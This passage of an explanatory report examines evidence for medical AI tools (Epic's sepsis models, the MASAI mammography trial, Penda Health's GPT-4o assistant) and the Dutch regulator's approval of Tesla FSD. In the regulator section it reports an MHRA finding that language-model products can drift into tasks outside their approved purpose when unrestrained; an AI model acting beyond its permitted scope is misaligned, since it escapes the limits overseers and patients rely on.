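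The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap between the two accuracy figures. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way predicts when doctors will recognise sepsis, which is of little help to a doctor who already suspects it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one American health authorities use, and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. A hospital buying an early warning tool needs to know how well it predicts sepsis before clinicians intervene.

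Michigan's poor result was not unusual. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled results for the same model from 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. But outside validation can also confirm a developer's figure. Epic's model for predicting which patients will deteriorate had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, almost exactly what the company had reported.

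### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022 and reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time outside testing supported the figure. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. The old model, run silently on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84.

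Most alerts were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The accuracy figures for Michigan also leave out 30% of sepsis cases, because those patients met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, when Epic advises against relying on the score. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so alerts could inflate the model's measured accuracy. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model arrived, which suggests this effect was small.

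*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by studying the new model at three Boston-area hospitals while staff could not see its alerts. It also showed how much the result depends on what the analyst counts. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. The usual analysis takes only the highest score from each hospitalisation, either in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, over the whole stay. By that measure the AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one. When the researchers instead checked, hour by hour, whether a recent high score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

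The usual analysis makes the alerts look better partly because it ignores false alarms that came earlier in the stay of a patient who later developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis also had less time to set off a false alarm, because they went home after a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse answering the alerts experiences.

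| Model and test | Hospitalisations or encounters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Epic's own figure | 405,000 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Version 1, University of Michigan | 38,455 | 0.63 |
| Version 1, Patel and colleagues, 11 sites pooled | 922,754 | 0.65 |
| Version 2, Wong and colleagues, per encounter | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Version 2, Wong and colleagues, per score, 12 hours ahead | 227,091 | 0.75–0.85 |
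| Version 2, Tuttle and colleagues, per hospitalisation | 31,951 | 0.86 |
| Version 2, Tuttle and colleagues, per score, 8 hours ahead | 31,951 | 0.62 |

The two teams' results per score differ considerably. One likely reason is that the four health systems had adjusted the model to their own past patients, while the Boston hospitals used it as supplied.

None of these studies measured whether the alerts reduced deaths, which depends on how staff respond as well as on accuracy. Staff might ignore an accurate alert, or might have acted just as early without it, and a mediocre alert could still help if it draws their attention to the right few patients. Measuring that effect requires comparing patients treated with the alert to similar patients treated without it.

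### Breast screening in Sweden

In the MASAI trial of breast screening, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported screening. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the final groups as 53,043 women with AI and 52,872 without.

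The software graded each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan graded 1 to 9, and two read each scan graded 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial tested a way of dividing the work between people and software.

An early safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises the later results, in which radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women (6.4 compared with 5.0) and had 44% less reading to do.

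Finding more cancers does not necessarily benefit patients. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and a woman whose scan reveals one may have unnecessary surgery. A system could achieve an excellent detection rate by finding only these extra cancers, without saving any lives. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They include cancers that the readers missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should turn up between screenings.

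Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported that outcome in *The Lancet* in January.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
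| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless says that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%, which the trial did not establish. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, a margin fixed in advance. The upper limit of 18% was just within that margin. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction.

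The higher sensitivity was statistically significant, but it doesn't settle the question about harmless cancers. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. If AI had found the extra cancers but prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the extra detections.

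The interval cancer figures give a better idea of the benefit of those detections. AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, and there were 0.21 fewer interval cancers. These figures suggest that about one in seven of the extra detections prevented an interval cancer, although the uncertainty allows anything from none to about half. The other extra cancers might have appeared at the next screening, later or never. Most of them were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, but we would expect small tumours whether or not finding them helped the women. There were also fewer large interval cancers with AI (38 compared with 48), which is encouraging but could easily be due to chance.

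The trial's strongest evidence is that the system saves labour. Radiologists did 44% less reading, with no sign that more cancers were missed. The trial gives less support to claims that AI prevents deaths, and none to having AI read scans without any radiologist. Countries where only one radiologist normally reads each scan would need a different comparison, since much of the saving came from dropping the second reader.

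### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Its AI Consult tool sends the notes of each visit to OpenAI's GPT-4o model as the clinician writes them. A green mark means no concern, a yellow mark comes with advice, and a red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but may then ignore it.

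*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports on the introduction of AI Consult over 39,849 visits. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Error rates were high in both groups. The published figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

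The benefit depended on management as well as software. In the first month, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, so treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then coached them, showed them how they compared with colleagues and appointed enthusiasts at each clinic. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. A clinic that bought the same software without this effort might see much less benefit.

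Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of that group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse it and selected the raters, though blinding the raters limits how far this could bias the result. The raters' reliance on written notes is a harder problem, because the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. The largest improvement was a 32% reduction in history-taking errors, so some of the gain may reflect fuller notes rather than better care.

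A trial later the same year measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) seen with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) seen without it.

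After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, but it was reasonable because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients without AI and 90 with it. The evidence of a benefit is still weak, because the benefit appears only after adjustment and is not statistically significant even then.

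Clinical notes improved again. In a sample of 2,000 visits, experts were considerably more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the clinician had the tool. But antibiotic prescribing for fever, the use of malaria drugs and the diagnosis of high blood pressure did not differ significantly, although some of these comparisons involved few patients. Better notes and fewer errors in the experts' judgment are surrogate measures, and here they did not lead to a measurable benefit for patients.

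The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. It had 9,347 patients. If treatment failures fell by 14%, about the same as the reduction in errors in the earlier study, a trial would need around 73,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even before allowing for similarities among patients of the same clinician.

### AI with little or no clinician review

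In the Swedish and Kenyan trials, a person made the final decision. Patients relied more directly on AI in a 2023 randomised trial of insulin dosing that Medical Economics describes. Patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their doses with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under usual care. This is a narrow task with a clear target, and reaching the best dose sooner does not necessarily mean less harm, since too much insulin can be dangerous.

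Broader systems have done well in simulations. MIRA, a system from Dresden and Heidelberg, interviews patients, orders tests and proposes treatments inside a simulated health record. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) reports that MIRA matched or exceeded doctors on hundreds of real emergency cases, but stresses that hospitals are not using it. A simulation can show whether the system reaches the right diagnosis from the available information, but not what happens when a real patient leaves out a symptom or fails to take the medicine.

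According to a JAMA article from August 2026, summarised by epocrates, AI is expected to do some clinical work autonomously by 2030, but regulation and liability are still based on a human supervising it. If that forecast is right, trials will need a group in which the AI acts alone, since results from supervised use cannot show how it performs unsupervised.

### What regulators see

Regulators often have much less evidence than these trials provide. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare*, by Tobey, Carr and two other lawyers (2026), cites a summit report from the American Medical Association's journal JAMA that FDA clearance does not necessarily require proof that patients do better. It also describes a study of roughly 1,000 FDA-cleared AI devices by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale. Most of the recalled devices from publicly traded companies had not undergone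 clinical testing, and many recalls came within a year of clearance.

Recalls so soon after clearance suggest that some faults could have been found beforehand. Most recalled devices lacked clinical testing, but that alone doesn't show that testing prevents recalls. Suppose 600 of 1,000 devices had no clinical testing and the makers recalled 60 in all. If 36 of the recalled devices were untested, most recalls would involve untested devices, but the recall rate would be 6% for both groups. If 48 were untested, the rate would be 8% for untested devices and 3% for tested ones. Even that difference might arise because the untested devices were more widely used, which gives faults more chances to appear. A clinical trial may also miss some faults, such as software that crashes on a particular scanner.

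Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) cites a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI. Nearly half tested models on questions like those in medical exams, and only 5% used real patient data. High exam scores also don't prove that a model can interpret medical images. Tobey and colleagues describe a Microsoft study from September 2025 in which leading models often answered questions about medical images correctly even after the researchers had removed the images.

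Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, runs the AI Airlock, in which it works with developers on real products to see where existing rules fail. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products, including a tool that writes up consultations and one that summarises hospital discharges. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that controlled testing alone does not sufficiently reproduce performance in real use, and that developers should plan their monitoring before release. It also finds that products built on language models can start doing things outside their approved purpose if nothing actively restrains them. These findings come from case studies and workshops, so they identify problems but do not show how common or how large they are.

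One warning from the Airlock is that clinicians may check a system less as they get used to it usually being right, so the MHRA advises against treating human oversight as a fixed safeguard. The Kenyan trial found the opposite problem. Experts considered about 92% of the red-alert advice they reviewed safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed it in only 20% of cases, and the experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. In both situations, the software's accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate the software and clinician are together.

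The MHRA also warns against confusing statistical significance with clinical importance. Agweyu and colleagues, for example, found a statistically significant difference in consultation times, although the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. With enough patients, a regulator that used statistical significance alone to trigger alerts would react to clinically unimportant changes.

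### Slow trials and changing software

Developers can fairly object that a trial's results may apply to software that is already out of date. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its main result appeared in January 2026. The trial tested version 1.7 of its software, and version 2.1 has since been released. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for one point in time, because newer models are likely to be better. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that even the systems in the 2026 simulation studies ran on base models that were out of date by publication.

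The delay has several causes, and only some are unavoidable. Interval cancers take up to two years to appear, and no trial design can shorten that wait. In Kenya, enrolment took 12 weeks and follow-up another two, and analysis and review took up most of the time before publication. Penda's first study was even faster to set up, because the company was already introducing the tool and only had to choose at random who got it first. The study used notes the clinics already kept and follow-up calls they already made.

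A health system could test each major update the same way, by giving the new version to half its clinicians for a few months. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year. If it recorded treatment failure for half of those visits, it would take about 19 weeks to collect the 73,000 patients needed to detect a 14% difference. That is slow compared with how often new models are released, but quick enough to catch a bad update before it has been in use for years. A much smaller clinic would have to pool its results with other clinics.

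Tests on stored data can partly fill the gap between trials. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of the mammography software on past scans. The newer version gave its highest grade to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5%, down from 45.0%. These results give some reassurance that the newer version is no worse than the one in the trial, but they also suggest that better detection scores need not mean fewer interval cancers. Hospitals can also check a new version on current patients by hiding its output from staff, as the Boston hospitals did with Epic's second model. Neither method can show how clinicians will respond to the new output.

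The objection also depends on hospitals replacing old software promptly. In August 2025, three years after Epic released its second sepsis model, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first, so the Michigan study's 2021 result was not out of date for them.

### Rare harms and unfamiliar hospitals

Even a large, well-run trial may be too small to rule out rare harms. In the Kenyan trial, reviewers attributed no serious adverse events to the AI among 4,693 patients. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,560, or roughly 255 serious events across Penda's 400,000 yearly visits. Deaths and hospital admissions from any cause affected 14 patients with AI and 17 without, a result compatible with anything from a 70% reduction in the odds to nearly a doubling. Agweyu and colleagues call the assistance safe in their summary, but they later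 caution, more accurately, that the trial could not establish equal safety. They cite simulations suggesting that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. Finding rare harms therefore requires monitoring after release, with a count of patients treated as well as adverse-event reports.

A trial is also weak evidence about places unlike those it covered. Penda is a private urban network with regular audits of its care, and the tool might help more in a rural clinic with lower standards, or less if the connection is slow and nobody coaches the staff. Sweden's screening programme has its own equipment, population and reading practice. Even within one country, results can vary widely. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's newer model, Michigan had to set its alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. Michigan would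 have missed more cases if it had copied Emory's setting.

Before switching on a sepsis alert, a hospital can measure the share of its own sepsis cases that the software catches. If it has 10,000 encounters a year and 3.3% involve sepsis, a year of data would include about 330 cases, enough to estimate that share to within about five percentage points. Measuring the effect on deaths would take far more patients than one hospital has, so the hospital must rely on trials elsewhere and judge how closely its own patients and staff resemble those in the trials.

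## How the Dutch regulator checked Tesla's evidence

The Netherlands approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, on 10 April 2026. The other 26 EU countries then had to decide how far to trust a review that RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, had carried out mostly on roads outside their own borders. RDW has described that review only in outline, and most of the detail comes from emails that journalists obtained through public-records requests.

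### The legal route

UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver stays responsible. Existing rules allow hands-free driving on motorways but require hands on the wheel elsewhere. Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, explains that Tesla's FSD departs from these rules by letting drivers take their hands off the wheel on other roads. FSD can also adapt its speed to surrounding traffic when it cannot determine the speed limit with certainty. Tesla needed some smaller exemptions as well, because the rules were written for separate functions and FSD works as a single system.

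Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation lets authorities approve new technology despite such conflicts. The applicant must show that the technology provides at least as much safety and environmental protection as the current requirements do. A national authority can then grant provisional approval in its own country and ask the European Commission to authorise it for the whole EU. Ford used Article 39 to get BlueCruise approved for hands-free driving on motorways.

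The Commission needs the support of the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, in which each member state has a vote. Approval requires 55% of the states (15 of the 27), together representing 65% of the EU's population. Any state may recognise the provisional approval on its own territory before the Commission decides.

The vote could also affect other manufacturers. If the Commission authorises the exemption, it must adapt the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the same provisions.

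Under Article 39, Tesla had to show that FSD was as safe as the existing rules require. A system can meet that test without being safer than a person driving unaided, so RDW could be right to approve FSD even if Tesla's public claims about saving lives were wrong.

### What RDW says it checked

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a parliamentary debate on 16 June, describes a review of more than 18 months. The authority reports more than 1,000 test runs and says it tested FSD for over 3,000 hours with its own equipment, on test tracks and public roads, in busy cities and in extreme weather.

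RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with FSD in Europe. It compared Tesla's test vehicles with the company's most recent models driven without FSD. RDW says it assessed whether the data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and validated how Tesla had collected them. RDW's own data experts then reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

RDW's review involved much more than reading a company's report, but the amount of driving limited what it could establish. European owners driving Teslas by hand have roughly one collision per million miles, so 1.8 million kilometres would produce about one. If RDW had spent all 3,000 hours driving at an average of 50 km/h, it would have covered 150,000 kilometres, less than a tenth of that distance. Neither distance is long enough to compare crash rates. RDW's tests could show how FSD behaves in chosen situations, which is the purpose of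 track tests, but the comparison with other Teslas must have depended mainly on events more frequent than collisions.

After approval, RDW required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. By the time of RDW's explanation, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands, or about 600 kilometres per car, "without any relevant incidents". RDW did not define "relevant", and the total distance is too small to show anything useful about deaths.

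It is less clear who would analyse such reports for other countries. At a working group meeting on 1 July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would analyse them for states that adopted the approval. RDW replied that it would contact a state's authorities if a situation arose there, according to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC).

### From "safer" to "at least as safe"

In April, RDW said that FSD's strict driver monitoring made it "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June, RDW gave the same reason for calling FSD "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems".

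The second claim is much weaker but closer to what Article 39 requires. Like the non-inferiority claim in the Swedish breast-screening trial, it needs a stated margin. RDW has not published one or explained why it changed the wording.

Both versions have a problem with the comparison, because RDW's account describes data on recent Teslas with and without FSD but mentions no measurements of BMW's, Ford's or any other company's system. Stricter monitoring is a plausible reason to expect fewer inattentive drivers, but this design feature does not by itself show that there are fewer crashes. A driver may also need closer monitoring because the system does more of the driving.

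ETSC had asked for evidence on this point six days after the approval. Its *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked how the car judges that a driver's hands are available, how it responds if they are holding a phone, and how much hands-free driving slows reactions. ETSC also asked how RDW had assessed overconfidence after weeks or months of use, which a test lasting a few hours with a professional driver would be unlikely to reveal.

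### Which statistics RDW relied on

In November 2024, Tesla sent RDW a link to its American safety statistics and claimed that more use of FSD "leads to safer roads", according to The Star. When Reuters reported this in June 2026, RDW replied that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics" and had "validated, tested and audited" the data Tesla collected during the review. RDW did not say whether it had assessed the American figures.

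The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, took a similar position, saying that people could doubt Tesla's safety claims but that they had not misled RDW (Nieuws.nl, *Karremans zet vraagtekens bij claim Tesla, maar zonder gevolgen*, 2026). He refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026).

This is a reasonable answer if the American figures played no part in the decision. RDW had already said in April that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable, because they use different software. By the same reasoning, the nearly two billion miles driven with FSD in North America, by far the largest record available, would be weak evidence that the European version is safe. The case for approval would then depend on the much smaller European record and RDW's own tests.

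The same principle limits what critics can conclude from American investigations. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* cites two open NHTSA investigations, one into FSD's failure to detect or warn of degraded cameras and another into traffic violations such as running red lights. Different software might not have these faults, but they are specific enough to test for, and RDW could say whether it tested for them and what it found.

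### A confidential file

RDW has published neither its test results nor the criteria FSD had to meet. Its general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, said in April, "We say: Trust us on this, we tested it extensively," as quoted in Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026).

Tesla pressed for secrecy from the start. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that in April 2025 a Tesla employee asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a particular document. The employee said Tesla could provide no more information "until this matter is clarified". RDW answered that manufacturers can always request an exemption from disclosure. It told Reuters that it decides for itself what counts as a trade secret and does not withhold information at Tesla's request.

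The case for confidentiality is stronger for software and engineering documents than for test results. A regulator learns more if companies can show it their designs without also showing them to competitors, and Tesla's message illustrates what may happen otherwise. But a rival would learn very little about how to build FSD from the number of times it failed to stop for a red light on a test route. RDW did not explain to Reuters how its conclusions about performance could reveal commercial secrets, and Oliver Carsten, a transport safety professor at the University of Leeds who has helped write European rules on automated driving, saw no reason to keep those conclusions private.

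Tesla further weakened the case for secrecy in September by publishing its own dashboard. Outsiders could then examine the company's analysis and find its flaws, but they still could not see whether RDW had noticed those flaws or what it had done about them.

### Fees and the depth of the review

Manufacturers pay for the regulator's work in Europe, but not in the United States. In April 2025, RDW billed Tesla €365,000 for five months of work. Electrek's *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports that Tesla called this an "extremely high cost" and withheld payment until it received an hour-by-hour account of each RDW employee's work on the project. Tesla also objected to paying for five RDW staff to visit its factory near Berlin.

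At that monthly rate, an 18-month review would cost about €1.3 million, or €33 for each of the nearly 40,000 Dutch cars that had FSD by June. The sum is small for a product Tesla sells by monthly subscription. Whether the dispute affected the review is more important.

A week after Tesla complained, an RDW employee invited it to suggest how the authority "might adjust or reduce the required effort moving forward". Other emails concerned the checks themselves:

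- Tesla argued that its own test reports should be enough without an RDW inspector present. RDW offered to watch some of the tests remotely.
- Tesla resisted a meeting about its over-the-air software updates. An RDW employee replied that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details" and did not question the quality of the process.
- Tesla asked for advance information about RDW's planned tests and for the names of the safety drivers. RDW agreed, according to Schröder (2026), in *Tesla FSD in Europa*.

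Claims Journal reports that five experts on automated vehicle regulation read the correspondence for Reuters and said its tone raised concerns about RDW's impartiality. Dutch staff had often written of "shared" or "mutual" objectives. RDW responded that it assesses every manufacturer objectively, and that contact with manufacturers is routine and does not compromise its independence or thoroughness.

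Friendly emails are weak evidence of a poor review, since 18 months of joint testing would be difficult without cooperation. Watching a test by video may also be adequate if the inspector chooses the test and can see the raw readings. Advance notice is a more serious concern because a company that knows the tests can prepare its car for them, although some notice is necessary to book a track or arrange a safety driver. RDW could have kept some of its tests secret until the day, but the published accounts do not establish whether it did, and RDW redacted large parts of the emails.

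The fees create a more general conflict of interest. A manufacturer needs only one national authority to sponsor its application, so authorities that depend on applicants for income may hesitate to become known as slow or expensive. This gives RDW a motive to be accommodating but doesn't show that RDW acted on that motive. The Commission could choose a second authority to repeat part of the work, which would reduce the problem without moving the cost to taxpayers.

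### Pressure on officials

In November 2024, a Tesla employee told RDW that starting vehicle tests that month was "mission critical for our leadership", which would judge the authority's "goodwill" by whether it met the date. A year later, Tesla also involved its customers, posting on X that RDW had committed itself to a schedule and urging drivers to thank the regulator. RDW asked people to stop getting in touch because it took up customer service time, and said their messages would not affect the schedule. Tesla was due to demonstrate compliance in February 2026, and RDW granted approval that April.

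Elon Musk encouraged shareholders to press regulators that same month. Stein-Helge Mundal of the Norwegian Public Roads Administration wrote that officials would need "a lot of effort to answer misled consumers". Tesla's policy manager, Ivan Komusanac, apologised to Mundal and said such emails usually didn't help the approval process. But regulators could not easily ignore the emails' claim that delay would lead to deaths. An official who believes FSD prevents deaths has a reason to approve it quickly, so the quality of the evidence for that belief matters even when the legal test is only equivalence.

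### What other authorities found

Nordic officials had doubts before and after the Dutch decision. In emails that Reuters obtained, Hans Nordin of the Swedish Transport Agency wrote that he was "quite surprised" that Tesla allowed FSD to exceed speed limits. Jukka Juhola of Traficom asked whether Tesla really meant to allow hands-free driving on icy roads with an 80 km/h limit. Others raised concerns about moose, phone use and the name "Full Self-Driving", which might lead drivers to believe that the car drives itself.

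Traficom's assessment in June was favourable overall. Traficom did not dispute that FSD could prevent accidents caused by human error, and noted that the system often made safer decisions than a person would. Its main concern was whether the driver could correct the remaining mistakes, since driver intervention is the main way to control risk. To intervene, a driver using FSD must first move their hands to a wheel that may already be turning. At 80 km/h, the car travels 11 metres for every half-second this takes. Traficom was also examining overtaking on winding roads, where the cameras may not see far enough, and how wear affects cars whose maintenance programme includes no regular inspections.

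Most of these questions concern conditions that are rare on Dutch roads. RDW says its tests included extreme weather, but the Netherlands is flat and has mild winters, so testing there cannot provide much evidence about steep, icy roads. Finland had, however, granted Tesla several permits to test there with its own drivers.

The version of FSD that RDW approved let the driver set a speed up to 50% above the detected limit, so a car in a 50 km/h zone could travel at 75. Tesla argued that drivers need flexibility when the car misreads a sign, and that a car that kept strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic. France's transport minister said in July that the country would not approve FSD in that form, citing speeding and inadequate monitoring of the driver. In September, ETSC (2026) argued that two of the speed functions broke UN and EU rules.

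On 3 November, RDW approved changes requested by Tesla, including a cut in the speed margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The system's limit in that 50 km/h zone would now be 55 km/h. RDW had known about the original margin, so the disagreement was over what it should accept, and more testing would not have resolved it. Scrutiny by other states improved the system in a way that the first review had not.

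### Why states accepted the approval, and where the vote stands

Lithuania was the first country to recognise the Dutch approval, followed by Estonia, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026). Belgium, Denmark and the Czech Republic were among the later ones. Prior (2026) reported in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* that Italy brought the total to 12 of the 27 EU states in November.

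Few of these states have given detailed public reasons. A Danish official, Frank Schack Rasmussen, wrote that the cars "did perform very well in the complex traffic" of Copenhagen's rush hour. The Greek regulator cited American data, a kind of evidence RDW says it does not use. Reuters found that other regulators were relying heavily on the Dutch review. Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* that Germany's transport minister also supported fast approval across the EU in October.

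Twelve approvals therefore provide much less assurance than twelve independent checks. If RDW overlooked a fault and the others accepted its file, all of them would have overlooked it. Authorities normally rely on another authority's review for type approval, and repeating every test 27 times would be wasteful. That reliance is less suitable for an exemption, because the first authority has no established standard to apply.

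Prior's headline count of three missing votes is also a simplification. A state that recognises the approval at home does not have to vote for it in the committee, and three more small countries could satisfy the 55% condition without reaching 65% of the population.

The committee discussed FSD at two meetings in 2026 without voting. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* that the next meeting moved from 1 to 7 and then to 15 December, and that the draft agenda mentions a possible vote for the first time. In Europe, Tesla has renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Jakobi reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that, as of early December, the Commission still required safety-related changes before it would approve the system across the EU.

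### What independent verification can mean

RDW, Tesla and their critics all speak of verification, but the word covers several kinds of work that catch different errors.

| Check | What the verifier does | Errors it can catch | What RDW says it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the analysis | Reads the developer's methods and calculations | An unfair comparator or a wrong calculation | Its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis |
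| Re-analysing raw records | Recalculates the results from the original logs | Events lost through filtering or coding | Unclear; it "analysed and evaluated" driving data |
| Auditing the data | Traces records back to the vehicles and tests how they are made | Missing or false records | Checked completeness and accuracy, and validated the collection process |
| Repeating tests | Runs the system itself | Results that nobody else can reproduce | More than 1,000 test runs |

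Suppose a developer reports 80 emergency braking events, 20% fewer than the 100 that manual driving would produce over the same distance. Its program has discarded another 30 because the driver took over just before the car braked. A reviewer who sees only the report will find the calculation correct. An analyst with the raw logs will count 110 events, 10% more than in manual driving. If the cars also failed to record 15 events, the logs are incomplete, and only an auditor who stages emergency stops and looks for them in the data is likely to notice.

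More demanding checks do not replace simpler ones. An auditor could confirm every record in Tesla's European study without objecting that professional drivers are a poor comparison for ordinary owners, a problem that a careful reader of the methods could spot in an afternoon.

RDW says it did at least three of the four. Nobody outside government can tell how thoroughly, because "validated, tested and audited" could describe a check of ten journeys or ten thousand. If all 1,000 test runs had succeeded, the rule of three would suggest that FSD fails in fewer than one run in 333, but RDW has not said how many runs failed or what counted as failure.

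Repeating a developer's tests can be fairly cheap. On Tesla's set routes in European cities, FSD failed about 3.7 tests per run. An authority that drove 50 of those runs with the same software and its own safety drivers should see about 186 failures, with a margin of roughly 15% if failures occur independently. Failures probably cluster, so the true margin would be somewhat wider. A count of 300 would still show that something was wrong with Tesla's figure or with the way its drivers decided when to intervene. The authority would need the routes and pass criteria from Tesla but not its logs, and could publish the result without revealing how the software works.

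## What certification rules require before use

RDW had to judge Tesla's system as an exception to rules written for simpler technology. Regulators are now writing rules for automated driving itself, and under several of these the developer must submit a safety case, a structured argument of the kind California already requires. A conventional rule might set a maximum stopping distance, which an inspector can measure, but an assessor has to judge whether the argument in a safety case is sound.

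### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim in a safety case is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car gives way to people on crossings". The evidence consists of test results, driving logs and analyses. The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim, and is the easiest part to leave unstated. Most such arguments are inductive, meaning the evidence can make the claim likely but not certain. Two competent assessors may therefore disagree about the same safety case.

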